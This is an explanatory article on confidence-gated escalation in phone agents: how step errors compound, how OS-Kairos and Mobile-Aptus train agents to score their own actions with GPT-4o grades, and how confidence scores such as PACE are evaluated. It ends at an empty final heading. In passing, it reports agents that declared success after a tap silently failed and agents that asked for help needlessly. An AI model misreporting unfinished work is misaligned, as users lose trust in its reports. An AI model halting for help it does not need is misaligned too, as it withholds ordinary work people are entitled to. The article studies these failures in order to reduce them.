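# Confidence-gated escalation in phone agents: when the agent acts alone and when it asks a person

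## How a phone agent works and how small errors ruin a task

A phone agent is an AI model that carries out a user's request by operating a smartphone's screen. It reads screenshots and taps, types and scrolls much as a person would, so it can use apps that software can't access any other way. Some ordinary phones now come with one. In March 2026, Google began rolling out a feature in which its Gemini assistant opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. By November, Google's list for the feature included 134 apps, 20 of them still in testing (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). The assistant stops at the same point in every purchase, however uncertain the earlier steps were. A confidence gate instead scores each action the agent proposes, lets the agent act alone when the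 score is high, and stops it for a person when the score is low.

Suppose someone asks a phone agent to find headphones under $50 on Amazon. The agent receives the request and a screenshot of the home screen, then proposes tapping the coordinates of the Amazon icon. Software on the phone carries out the tap, the screen changes, and the agent receives a new screenshot and a record of its actions so far. It continues to propose one action at a time: tap the search bar, type "headphones", submit, tap the filter button, set the price. Each screenshot and the action that follows it make up one step. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their agents seven actions to choose from: tap, scroll, type, go back, go to the home screen, declare the task complete, or declare it impossible. The loop runs until the agent declares the task complete or impossible, or reaches its step limit.

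The filter button is a likely place for this request to go wrong. In one shopping example from Cheng and colleagues, the agent proposed scrolling up at the fifth step when it should have tapped the filter. Scrolling is a valid action, so the phone doesn't flag the mistake, and an agent working alone continues with an unfiltered list.

### From one step to a whole task

Researchers measure an agent by its step success rate, the share of steps at which it took the right action, and its task success rate, the share of tasks it completed. Many tests use recordings, which store each screen of a task with the right action for it. Researchers then compare the agent's proposed actions with the stored ones. Cheng and colleagues count a tap as right if it lands within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point, typing if the text is right, and a scroll if the direction is right. In tests on recordings,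 a task succeeds only if every step is right.

A phone agent must get every step of a task right to complete it, so its chance of success falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a task has k steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

| Step success | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
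|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To finish nine out of ten ten-step tasks, an agent must get almost 99% of its steps right. Ten steps is not an extreme length. The tasks that Cheng and colleagues collected average about five screens, but the web-shopping recordings in AITZ, an older dataset they also used, average thirteen.

Their pilot experiment shows the effect on real agents. They drew 350 instructions at random from a deliberately difficult set and gave them to OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, an open agent with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Working alone, it got 59.12% of steps right and finished 17% of tasks. It chose the right type of action at 97.69% of steps, so most of its errors were taps in the wrong place or the wrong text in a box. Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model of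 the same size, finished none of the tasks. An agent guided at every step by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, got 86.74% of steps right and finished 62% of tasks. GPT-4o's guidance still left about one step in eight wrong, and a person in its place might have done better or worse.

For five-step tasks, the formula predicts a task success rate of 7% for the agent alone and 49% for the guided agent. Both measured rates are higher, as one would expect if errors cluster in the same tasks, because a task with three wrong steps still counts as only one failure. Cheng and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each step's success rate varied at random. The unaided agent's task success rate came out near zero, lower than in their pilot.

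Recovery is an even bigger problem for the formula. On a live phone, an agent that opens the wrong product can go back, open the right one and still complete the task. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,718 runs by eleven models in ten commercial apps and labelled each step according to whether it stayed on a workable path to the goal. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the screen and its controls.) Of the successful runs, 51.24% contained at least one detour or loop. After leaving the path, the models returned to it in 56% to 86% of cases, usually within about two steps.

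If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − r). With 95% step success and four in five errors repaired, that chance drops from 5% to 1%, and the ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%. With 56% repaired, the bottom of the measured range, it succeeds about 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that the error can be undone and that the agent has enough steps left to undo it. A sent message or a completed payment usually can't be undone, and Zhang and colleagues excluded payments and orders from their tasks, so their recovery rates come from mistakes that are easier to repair. Good recovery also doesn't make up for poor steps. With detailed instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered from 81% of its detours but succeeded on only 34% of tasks.

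Results by task length suggest the same. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated copies of 17 popular apps and scored only the final outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 58.87% of tasks that take a person up to five steps and 54.29% of those that take six to ten. If every step had the same independent chance of ruining the task, doubling the length would have squared the first figure, giving about 35%. At eleven steps or more, success dropped to 28.15%. Recovering from errors may help an agent finish tasks of medium length, but the best model still failed most of the long ones.

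### Three kinds of trouble

Some requests lack something that only the user can supply, such as a choice of colour or the password for an account that the app has logged out. More accurate tapping does not help in these cases. The agent has to ask, and agents often don't. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants that choose among options in a text listing. The assistant's stored notes on the user sometimes listed a preference as undecided and included an instruction to consult the user. The assistants asked in only 46% of those episodes, and individual models ranged from 13% to 92%.

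Other failures come from the limits of the model itself. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, sorted 105 failed runs of a simple agent in which one model did everything. In 31 it misread the screen or missed its target, in 20 it repeated the same failing action, in 10 it lost track of which steps it had finished, and in 9 its typing went wrong. A model can also answer a question about a screen correctly but act wrongly on it. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, describe a model that correctly reported no pizza on a restaurant screen when asked directly, but tapped scrambled eggs with tomato when running as an agent. A person or a stronger model can usually take over a step like that without knowing anything private about the user.

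The phone itself causes the remaining errors. Pop-ups cover the screen, the system refuses a permission, the network drops, or a button moves. (Cheng and colleagues call these "environmental hijacks", but use "unexpected interruptions" for the model's own hallucinations.) *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added 24 kinds of disturbance to an existing test and looked at what went wrong. When the layout shifted, agents kept tapping the old spot, in extreme cases dozens of times. When a tap silently failed to register, some agents continued with the plan and declared success, although the screen had never changed. Some followed an advertisement as if it were part of the task, and others closed the pop-up correctly but then lost track of the original goal.

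Slow models can also fail because the screen changes before they act. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7 seconds per step in tests by Sui and colleagues. In one run, a model correctly targeted a cinema in a list, but the app inserted a new item above it before the tap landed, and the agent opened something else. A confidence score computed from the screenshot cannot reflect later changes, so the agent could be right to be confident when it chooses a tap, and the gate could still let an error through.

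### Phone agents in 2026

The top phone agents have reached the maximum score on AndroidWorld, the best-known test. It consists of 116 tasks in 20 apps on live Android devices, and a program checks the result. On 9 November 2026, its public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, against 80% for people. Favreau and colleagues describe another system, from the company Minitap, which solved every task in at least one of three runs, averaged 98.0%, and solved 94.0% of tasks in all three. It divides the work among five agents, reads typed text back from the phone, and checks the goal against the screen before finishing. Much of the gain comes from these features. On 90 of the tasks, an early version of the system scored 79.4%, while a single model without them scored 41.7%.

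Agents score much lower on everyday commercial apps. Sui and colleagues tested twelve models on 350 tasks in 94 such apps, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0%. It completed 69.4% of tasks with at most two conditions and 58.0% of those with more, so adding filters to the headphone search makes failure more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, completed 63.91% with a limit of fifteen actions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.27% overall on Feng and colleagues' simulated apps.

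Part of this gap arises because the three tests used older models. One of the systems at 100% on AndroidWorld runs on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in those tests, and none of the tests included a system from the top of the leaderboard. Their figures probably understate what the best agents could do in late 2026. But there is also good reason to think that AndroidWorld scores depend on its particular apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) kept the request fixed and changed only the app, for example from one calendar to another. Average success across eleven agents fell from 38.7% to 27.3%, and the agents that did best on the original apps tended to lose the most. Disturbances caused larger drops, of between 13 and 36 percentage points for the eight open agents that Liu and colleagues tested. Those were fairly small models, of 2 to 32 billion parameters,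 and larger ones may lose less.

### The gate and its threshold

An agent that completes perhaps two tasks in three should stop at the steps it is likely to get wrong. A gate is the rule that decides when it stops, by comparing a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the proposed action is to be right, with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the action. If the score is lower, the agent stops and a person or a stronger model decides or acts. Such a step is called a handover. Cheng and colleagues trained an agent, OS-Kairos, to score each action it proposes from 1 to 5, with a usual threshold of 4. If it proposed the mistaken scroll with a score of 2, it would stop, the user would tap the filter button, and the agent would continue from the filtered list.

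The agent hands over whenever a score falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it less independent. It never hands over if the threshold is at the bottom of the scale, and it hands over at every step if the threshold is above the top. The pilot experiment in effect measured both ends, with 17% of tasks finished when there were no handovers and 62% when there was one at each step. *Coati* (2026) describes another phone agent, which lets the user set the threshold by choosing a fast, balanced or accurate mode. The fast mode immediately runs every choice aimed directly at the goal, while the accurate mode requires a score of at least 0.8. That agent sends low-scoring actions to a slower reasoning model rather than to a person.

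A gate can fail in two ways. Over-execution means acting alone at a step where the agent should have stopped, and Cheng and colleagues built OS-Kairos to reduce it. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) uses the same term for redundant actions, such as switching Bluetooth on and then off again after the task is done. Over-soliciting means asking for help at a step the agent would have got right. In *Mobile-Aptus*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found it in agents that earlier researchers had trained to ask for help.

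The ten-step task shows how these two failures trade off. An agent with 95% step success makes, on average, one wrong move in every two tasks. Asking the user at every step would catch it, but would take twenty questions. Suppose instead that a gate stops four out of five wrong moves and the user always corrects them. Task success then rises from 60% to 90%, as it did when the agent repaired the same share of errors itself. For that improvement, the user is interrupted four times in every five tasks if half of the stops are needed, and four times per task if only one in ten is needed.

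## Training an agent to score its own actions

A language model will rate its own actions from 1 to 5 when prompted, but the rating may have little to do with how well it acts. When Cheng and colleagues tried prompting alone on OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, the open agent from their pilot experiment, the extra instructions made it worse at following the rest of the prompt. So they trained the agent to score its actions. This training requires thousands of examples, each with a screen, an action the agent itself proposed there, and a grade for that action.

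### How GPT-4o grades the agent

Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 instructions from public datasets and human designers, and used GPT-4 to add variety. The instructions are in English and Chinese and cover about a dozen apps, and many are deliberately difficult, like those in the pilot experiment. The team connected real phones to a server running the agent, and GPT-4o supervised every run.

GPT-4o first splits the instruction into steps, such as opening Amazon, tapping the search bar and typing the search term. The procedure at each screen is then as follows.

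1. GPT-4o looks at the screenshot and decides which step on the list comes next.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. GPT-4o proposes its own action for the same screen. To help it aim, two small image models read the text on the screen and supply the coordinates of each piece.
4. GPT-4o compares the two actions and grades the agent's from 1 to 5.
5. If the grade is 5, the phone carries out the agent's action. If it is lower, the phone carries out GPT-4o's action.
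6. GPT-4o checks whether the step and the whole task are finished. If the step is not, the agent tries it again.

The grading prompt presents the agent as a student and GPT-4o's own action as the teacher's answer, which is worth full marks. GPT-4o gives the agent's action a 1 if it definitely cannot achieve the current goal, a 3 if it has some chance, a 4 if it very likely will, and a 5 if it definitely will. If the two actions are of different types, such as a scroll and a tap, the grade can't go above 3. If both are taps, the agent's can earn a 5 when it lands close to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o must deduct points when they land far apart.

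Replacing the weaker actions keeps the agent from getting stuck early in most tasks, which would leave the later screens without labels. But it also means that the agent's mistakes almost never take effect, so the training data contain few of the screens those mistakes lead to. The agent reaches such screens on a user's phone when an error passes the gate.

After the runs, Cheng and colleagues checked and cleaned the recordings, which left 5,132 labelled screens. They used 4,078 for training and the rest for testing. Grades of 5 were concentrated at routine steps such as opening an app or tapping a search bar.

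They also made labels for AITZ and for Meta-GUI, another set of recorded phone tasks. These sets had no live run to supervise, so GPT-4o compared the agent's action with the recorded one. GPT-4o's own actions would have been a poor basis for the labels, since they matched the recordings at only 22.69% of steps in AITZ and 32.72% in Meta-GUI.

### From a grade to a handover

At the first screen of the headphone search, the agent proposes tapping the Amazon icon. GPT-4o proposes much the same tap, so the grade is 5. At the fifth screen, the agent proposes scrolling up, while GPT-4o proposes tapping the filter button. A scroll and a tap are different types of action, so the grade can be at most 3. Suppose it is 2. The phone taps the filter button, and the run continues from the filter menu.

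The training example for that screen still contains the scroll. Its input is the request, the screenshot and the actions so far, and its output is "scroll up" followed by a score of 2. The team knows the right action and could have taught the agent that instead, but it kept the scroll to teach the agent which of its own actions to doubt. For that, the score has to stay with the action it rates.

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent, which means that they continued the training of an existing model on these new examples. A language model produces its output in small pieces, each of which depends on the pieces before it. Because the score comes last, it depends on the action that the agent has just written. In *Mobile-Aptus*, which starts from the same training, Wu and colleagues write this as a product:

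P(action, score | input) = P(action | input) × P(score | action, input)

The first factor is the probability of the action, and the second is the probability of the score given that action. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B proposed these actions itself, so training should change the first factor little. The agent mostly learns to score the actions. Cheng and colleagues trained on the examples for eight passes and found that learning the action and score together was more stable than learning them as separate tasks.

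When the trained agent, OS-Kairos, sees a similar list of products, it may again propose scrolling, but now it follows the action with a score of 2. This is below the usual threshold of 4, so the agent hands over the step. If the score were 4 or 5, it would scroll on its own.

Wu and colleagues use a slightly different rule in *Mobile-Aptus*. The agent hands over when its score is equal to or below the threshold, so at a threshold of 4 it acts alone only on a score of 5. However, their algorithm for correcting scores counts a 4 as high enough. This difference matters a good deal because there are only five possible scores, and "a threshold of 4" may mean different things in different systems.

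### What a grade of 5 means

A grade of 5 means that GPT-4o judged the agent's action to be as good as its own. GPT-4o gives the grade before anything happens on the phone, so a 5 does not mean that the action led to a completed task. Actions graded below 5 never run, so the recording cannot show whether they would have worked.

The labels therefore depend on how good GPT-4o is at using a phone. On the test screens, GPT-4o's actions matched the final, cleaned recordings 76.35% of the time. If the agent is right and GPT-4o is wrong, the agent gets a low grade and learns to ask for help it doesn't need. If both make the same mistake, the agent gets a 5 and learns to be confident in an error. The cleaning presumably removed some of these cases, so fewer than a quarter of the labels may be based on a wrong answer.

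Even a correct answer from GPT-4o can produce a bad label, because there is often more than one way to do something on a phone. In an example from *Beyond Binary* (2026), the user wants to subscribe to OpenAI's YouTube channel and the agent is already on the channel's page. Of 36 possible actions on that screen, two hit the Subscribe button or its edge. Another six, such as opening the channel's menu, also lead to a subscription but take longer. If the agent chose one of those six and GPT-4o chose the button, the agent would lose points because the two taps would be far apart. The limit of 3 for different types of action is even cruder. Tapping an app's back arrow and using the phone's back command often do the same thing, but only the first is a tap, so the agent would have to hand over.

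These problems all make the grades too low, but overall GPT-4o's grades were higher than a comparison with the recordings would have given. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B's actions differed from the recorded ones at 38.64% of test steps, but only 28.60% of steps were labeled for handover. So at least one step in ten had an action that differed from the recording but was graded high enough to run alone. Some of these actions were probably good alternatives, like the YouTube one, and others were probably mistakes that GPT-4o graded too high.

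Evidence from a team independent of *Mobile-Aptus* suggests that GPT-4o lets mistakes through, or at least grades phone actions badly. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to judge whether proposed actions moved a task forward, even where they differed from the recording. On phone screens, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 62.79% of the time and the newer GPT-5 agreed 69.18% of the time, which is not far above guessing for a yes-or-no question. The paper also notes earlier findings that general models used as graders tend to accept too much.

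In the same work, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge actions, using 50,000 right actions and 50,000 that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. Training lowered the model's accuracy from 58.27% to 55.42%. When they instead made the wrong actions by altering right ones, for example by moving a tap to another button, accuracy rose to 60.03%. The most likely explanation is that many of the actions GPT-4o marked as wrong were fine.

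GPT-4o had an easier task in OS-Kairos because it was given a list of steps, the positions of the text on the screen and its own answer for comparison. I expect this made its grades better than the 62.79% suggests, but it's hard to guess by how much. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), experts checked two model graders on 200 randomly chosen steps. They agreed with the grader that judged actions before they ran on 88.7% of steps, and with the grader that also saw the next screen on about 90%. The same check on 200 OS-Kairos labels would take little time. It could show how accurate the labels are, and would show whether the errors are mostly unnecessary doubts or mostly misplaced confidence.

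### Does a better grader make a better gate?

Cheng and colleagues repeated the training with labels from a different grader, Alibaba's commercial model Qwen-VL-Max. The agent was then right about whether to hand over at 57.63% of steps, compared with 86.87% when it was trained on GPT-4o's labels.

An agent that never asked for help would have been right at 71.40% of steps, because only 28.60% were labeled as needing a handover. The agent trained on GPT-4o's labels beat that baseline by about 15 percentage points. If both agents were tested against the same labels, the one trained on Qwen-VL-Max's labels did worse than an agent that never asked for help.

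But the lower figure, 57.63% for Qwen-VL-Max, can't be right as it stands. The share of right decisions is a weighted average of how often the agent was right when it stopped and how often it was right when it carried on. Cheng and colleagues report these as 61.50% and 91.55%, so the average can't be below 61.50%. The table also seems to mix datasets, since the step and task results in GPT-4o's row are identical to those for Meta-GUI, while the handover results are identical to those for the OS-Kairos data.

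It is also unclear whose labels the test used. If GPT-4o's labels served as the right answers for both agents, the agent that learned from GPT-4o had an advantage. If each agent was tested against its own grader's labels, the result shows how easy each grader is to imitate, not how good it is. The other two results also favour GPT-4o (70.75% for steps where the agent stopped and 96.44% for steps where it carried on), so the choice of grader probably does matter, but the 29-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

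### Correcting scores on the wrong side of the threshold

OS-Kairos asks for help too often. Wu and colleagues report a handover precision (the share of handovers that were needed) of 70.75% on the OS-Kairos data, so roughly three in ten handovers were unnecessary. They give their own agent, Mobile-Aptus, a second round of training to fix this.

The researchers first run the fine-tuned agent on its own training examples and compare its scores with the labels. Only a score on the wrong side of the threshold counts as an error. If the threshold is 4, giving a score of 1 when the label is 3 makes no difference, because the agent stops either way. Giving a 3 when the label is 5 causes an unnecessary stop, and giving a 5 when the label is 2 lets a doubtful action through.

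For every such error, the researchers look for similar examples in the training data. One model turns each example's text into numbers, and another does the same for its screenshot. Together these numbers form a vector, and the closest matches are the examples whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the error's. If the agent misjudged a scroll on a page of headphones, the search might find pages of shoes or phone cases with the same layout. The idea is that the agent probably misunderstands that whole kind of screen, so more examples of it should help.

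Each match then yields a pair of outputs. The preferred one is the labelled action with its labelled score. The rejected one is whatever the agent produced, if its score was on the wrong side. If the agent was already right, Wu and colleagues make up a bad output by choosing the score furthest from the label, so a label of 5 gets a rejected score of 1, and a label of 2 gets a 5. (A label of 3 is equally far from 1 and 5, and a rejected score of 1 would teach the agent nothing about when to stop.)

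The agent learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on two outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Each update makes the preferred output more likely compared with the rejected one, and measures the change against the model as it was before this round of training. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

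Here π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under the earlier one, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

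When both outputs contain the same action, the probability of that action cancels out of the formula, leaving only the scores. A pair with "scroll up, 2" as preferred and "scroll up, 5" as rejected therefore changes the agent's confidence in the scroll without directly making it more or less likely to scroll. If the actions differ, training also affects which action the agent chooses.

On the OS-Kairos data, this second round raised handover precision from 70.75% to 84.83%. Most of the gain came from the search for similar examples, since precision reached only 74.89% without it. Handovers fell from 1.59 to 1.06 per task.

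The correction also removed some needed handovers. Multiplying handovers by precision shows that needed handovers fell from about 1.12 to 0.90 per task, while unneeded ones fell from about 0.47 to 0.16. On the same figures, the catch rate, which is the share of steps needing help at which the agent stopped, fell from roughly 92% to 74%. The share of right decisions rose only from 86.87% to 88.62%, because the new misses offset much of the gain from fewer unneeded handovers.

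The starting point may explain this. Before the correction, the agent made about five unnecessary stops for every necessary one it missed. If the training data had a similar balance, most searches began with a score that was too low, and the resulting pairs would generally have pushed scores up. Someone more concerned about missed errors could include fewer pairs that correct low scores, though Wu and colleagues don't test this.

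The correction helped much less on other datasets. Precision rose from 71.64% to 73.27% on AITZ and barely changed on Meta-GUI or AndroidControl, a large set of recordings from 833 apps. On AndroidControl, the share of correct decisions fell by about two points. Wu and colleagues argue that needed and unneeded help are hard to tell apart in these datasets. That may be true, but the same grading method produced the labels, so the problem is as much with the labels as with the test.

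### Training time, delay and a change of agent

Training on the OS-Kairos data took Wu and colleagues only 3 hours and 22 minutes, with 1 hour 46 minutes for fine-tuning, 7 minutes for finding similar examples and 1 hour 30 minutes for preference training. In use, the average time per step rose from 1.02 to 1.11 seconds. This adds less than half a second to a five-step task, which a user would hardly notice next to the time it takes to answer a single question.

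Those hours do not include making the labels. GPT-4o has to find the current step, propose an action, grade the agent's action and check for completion, so each screen takes about four calls. Labelling 5,132 screens takes about 20,000 calls, plus retries, phones and human checking. A smaller set might be enough. Cheng and colleagues got 84.47% of handover decisions right when they trained on 60% of the recordings and 86.87% when they trained on 80%, although the test recordings also changed.

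The bigger drawback is that the labels apply to only one agent. The score of 2 for scrolling on the headphone page reflects a weakness of OS-Atlas-Pro-7B. Another agent might tap the filter button there without trouble and deserve a 5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the whole labelling process must be repeated whenever someone replaces the agent.

Cheng and colleagues trained smaller models, down to 2 billion parameters, on the labels they had made for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, and these worked well. But the smaller models learned the larger agent's actions along with its scores, so the labels still applied to what they did. This method is useful for putting a gated agent on a cheaper phone, but not for building a better agent, because the new model would learn to copy the old one's mistakes.

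A better agent may need a better grader. GPT-4o could teach OS-Atlas-Pro-7B because it was clearly stronger, getting 76.35% of test steps right compared with 61.36%. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the same data, a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 77.28% right with no special training. If GPT-4o graded Qwen3-VL-8B, many of the disagreements between them would be GPT-4o's mistakes, and Qwen3-VL-8B would learn to ask for help at steps it already gets right.

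## Other sources of a confidence score and how to test them

A trained score from 1 to 5 needs new labels for every agent, but other confidence scores need fewer labels or none. A developer's options depend on access to the model. A developer who runs an open model can read every number it computes, but a commercial model used over the internet may return only text.

### Four ways to get a score

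The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few words to each reply, but it's less clear what the percentage should refer to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 with each action, meant to match the chance that the whole task succeeds. The argument is that several actions may be valid at any step, so only the final outcome gives a clear label. Scoring the whole task avoids the trouble GPT-4o had with good alternatives, but it makes the number harder to use in a gate. An agent that has correctly tapped Amazon's search bar might still report 30% because it often fails at the filter menu later, and it would then ask a person about a step it had already got right.

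Another way to get a confidence score is to run the agent several times on the same screen and see whether it taps the same place each time. A model's output is partly random, so repeated runs can differ. *SafeGround* (2026), which also sets a threshold with an error guarantee, divides the screen into a grid and measures how densely the taps fall in each area. It then checks how closely the areas compete, how widely the taps are scattered, and whether one area dominates. If six of ten taps land on the filter button and four on the sort button beside it, the agent should probably not act alone. The method needs only the taps, so it works with commercial models, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. It also misses any error that the agent repeats every time.

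Token probabilities require almost no extra computation. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Low probabilities for the chosen tokens suggest that the action is doubtful. The developer needs to see these probabilities, but commercial services often withhold them.

Probes need the most access to the model because they use its internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a screen but doesn't include in its reply. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to tell right actions from wrong ones. Related methods measure how far the internal state is from the states the model produced on familiar examples. A probe still needs labelled actions from the agent it will be used on, but comparing taps with known targets can provide the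 labels without a grader like GPT-4o.

### Testing scores on ten steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets six right, and two scores, A and B, each rate all ten steps. The invented results below are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The last two columns show what happens if the agent acts alone on every step down to that row and hands the rest to a person.

| Step | Score A | Score B | Right? | Share of steps run | Errors among steps run |
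|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 85% | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% | no | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 94% | 70% | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 93% | 40% | no | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 92% | 30% | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% | no | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | no | 100% | 40% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) tests the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right actions and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong action at step 4 scores below three right ones, the one at step 7 scores below five, and those at steps 9 and 10 score below all six. That makes 20 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get about 0.5. Both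 scores in the table put the steps in the same order, so both get 0.83.

Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of actions that were right. Score A averages 94.5%, but only 60% of the actions were right. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group steps with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of right actions in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A's scores are all in the nineties, so they form one group with an error of 0.345. If we split B's scores at 50%, the upper six average 82.5% and 83.3% of those actions were right, while the lower four average 25% and 25% of those actions were right, so B's error is 0.005.

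So a score can rank steps well and still be far too high. With a threshold of 80%, an agent using score A would act alone at all ten steps and make all four errors. With score B, it would act alone at four steps and make one error. Score A would still be useful with a threshold of 94%, because the agent would hand over four steps, including three it would have got wrong, and make only one error. But finding that threshold requires testing the agent first.

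Good calibration isn't enough either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a score that never changes can be perfectly calibrated. A score of 60% at every step in the table would have a calibration error of zero, but the gate couldn't use it to tell right actions from wrong ones. The calibration error also depends on how researchers group the steps. With groups ten points wide, B's error rises from 0.005 to 0.275, because most groups then contain only one or two steps. The Brier score avoids groups by averaging the squared difference between each score and the outcome, counting a right action as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better, and the results are 0.34 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.24 for the constant score.

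The last two columns of the table trace the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of steps the agent runs. Of these tests, this one is closest to what a user would notice. Running only the 60% of steps with the highest scores cuts the error rate from 40% to 17%. Running only half would be no safer, because one of the wrong actions has a high score.

In *Act2Intention* (2026), one model guesses what a phone user wants to do next, and an agent carries out the guess if its confidence score is high enough. Carrying out every guess succeeded 22.7% of the time. With a threshold of 0.60, the agent ran 40% of the guesses and succeeded at 29.4% of them. With a threshold of 0.80, it ran 14% and succeeded at 34.6%. If all three figures come from the same guesses, those held back at 0.60 would have succeeded about 18% of the time and included nearly half of all the successes.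 Using the score makes the agent modestly safer but holds back many good actions.

### Why the first digit of a tap matters most

Many agents write a tap as two three-digit numbers on a fixed grid, such as 502 across and 340 down. Writing 602 instead of 502 moves the tap 100 units to the side, probably onto a different button, while writing 508 moves it only six units and probably still hits the right one. Ordinary token scores give doubt about the first digit the same weight as doubt about the last.

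Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, propose a score called PACE that takes this difference into account. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. If p is the probability of each candidate for a digit, the entropy of that digit is

H = −Σ p ln p

This is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten digits are equally likely. PACE then weights the entropies by place. For a single three-digit coordinate,

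PACE = −(100 × H(hundreds) + 10 × H(tens) + H(units)) / 111

The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. The hundreds digit gets about 90% of the weight.

Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B show the effect. In a click that hit its target, the hundreds digit had an entropy of 0.19 and the units digit 2.29. The area was nearly certain, but the exact point was not. In a click that missed, the hundreds digit had an entropy of 2.06 and the units digit 0.27. A plain average over the three digits gives 1.41 for the hit and 0.92 for the miss, so the miss looks safer. Weighting the digits by place value gives 0.35 and 1.90, which correctly ranks the miss as riskier. When the researchers asked the agent whether each click was correct, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.98 both times.

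Li and colleagues tested PACE and twelve other scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 requests to click something in professional desktop software. Five of the scores had the following AUROCs.

| Score | Relative cost | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score from 1 to 10 | 1× | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 10× | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
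| Entropy of all tokens | 1× | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Entropy of coordinate digits | 1× | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 1× | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The stated scores were worse than random, since wrong clicks tended to get higher scores than right ones. Using only the coordinates improved on all-token entropy by about 0.03 on average, and the place weights added another 0.02. The weights helped more on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier set of 1,272 requests on phone, web and desktop screens, where they added an average of 0.07 across eight agents.

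Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in an agent's output hides uncertainty about the click coordinates, because most of the other tokens are formatting that hardly varies and is easy to predict. MAI-UI-8B's average token probability fell only from 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2 to 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, while the share of clicks it got right fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) found that confidence in the coordinate tokens was clearly higher for correct clicks than for incorrect ones on ScreenSpot-V2, and used that confidence in place of human labels to train a model further.

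On ScreenSpot-v2, stopping EvoCUA-8B at the 10% of clicks with the lowest PACE scores prevented 36.7% of its wrong clicks, and stopping it at the lowest 30% prevented 72.2%. The agent got 91% of clicks right, so it made about nine errors in every 100 clicks. Ten stops would catch about three of those errors, and thirty would catch six or seven. Even with a good score, roughly two-thirds of the stops at the 10% setting and four-fifths at the 30% setting would be unnecessary, because most of the clicks were already right.

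PACE also needs access to token probabilities, and the agent must write each digit as a separate token on a fixed scale. An agent that splits its probability between 499 and 500 looks very doubtful about the hundreds digit, although the two taps are one unit apart. PACE does not cover typed text or scrolling, and it can't separate doubt about where to tap from doubt about what the user wants. Its scores rank clicks but are not probabilities, so Li and colleagues recommend a separate calibration step for anyone who needs probabilities.

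### Training the percentage directly

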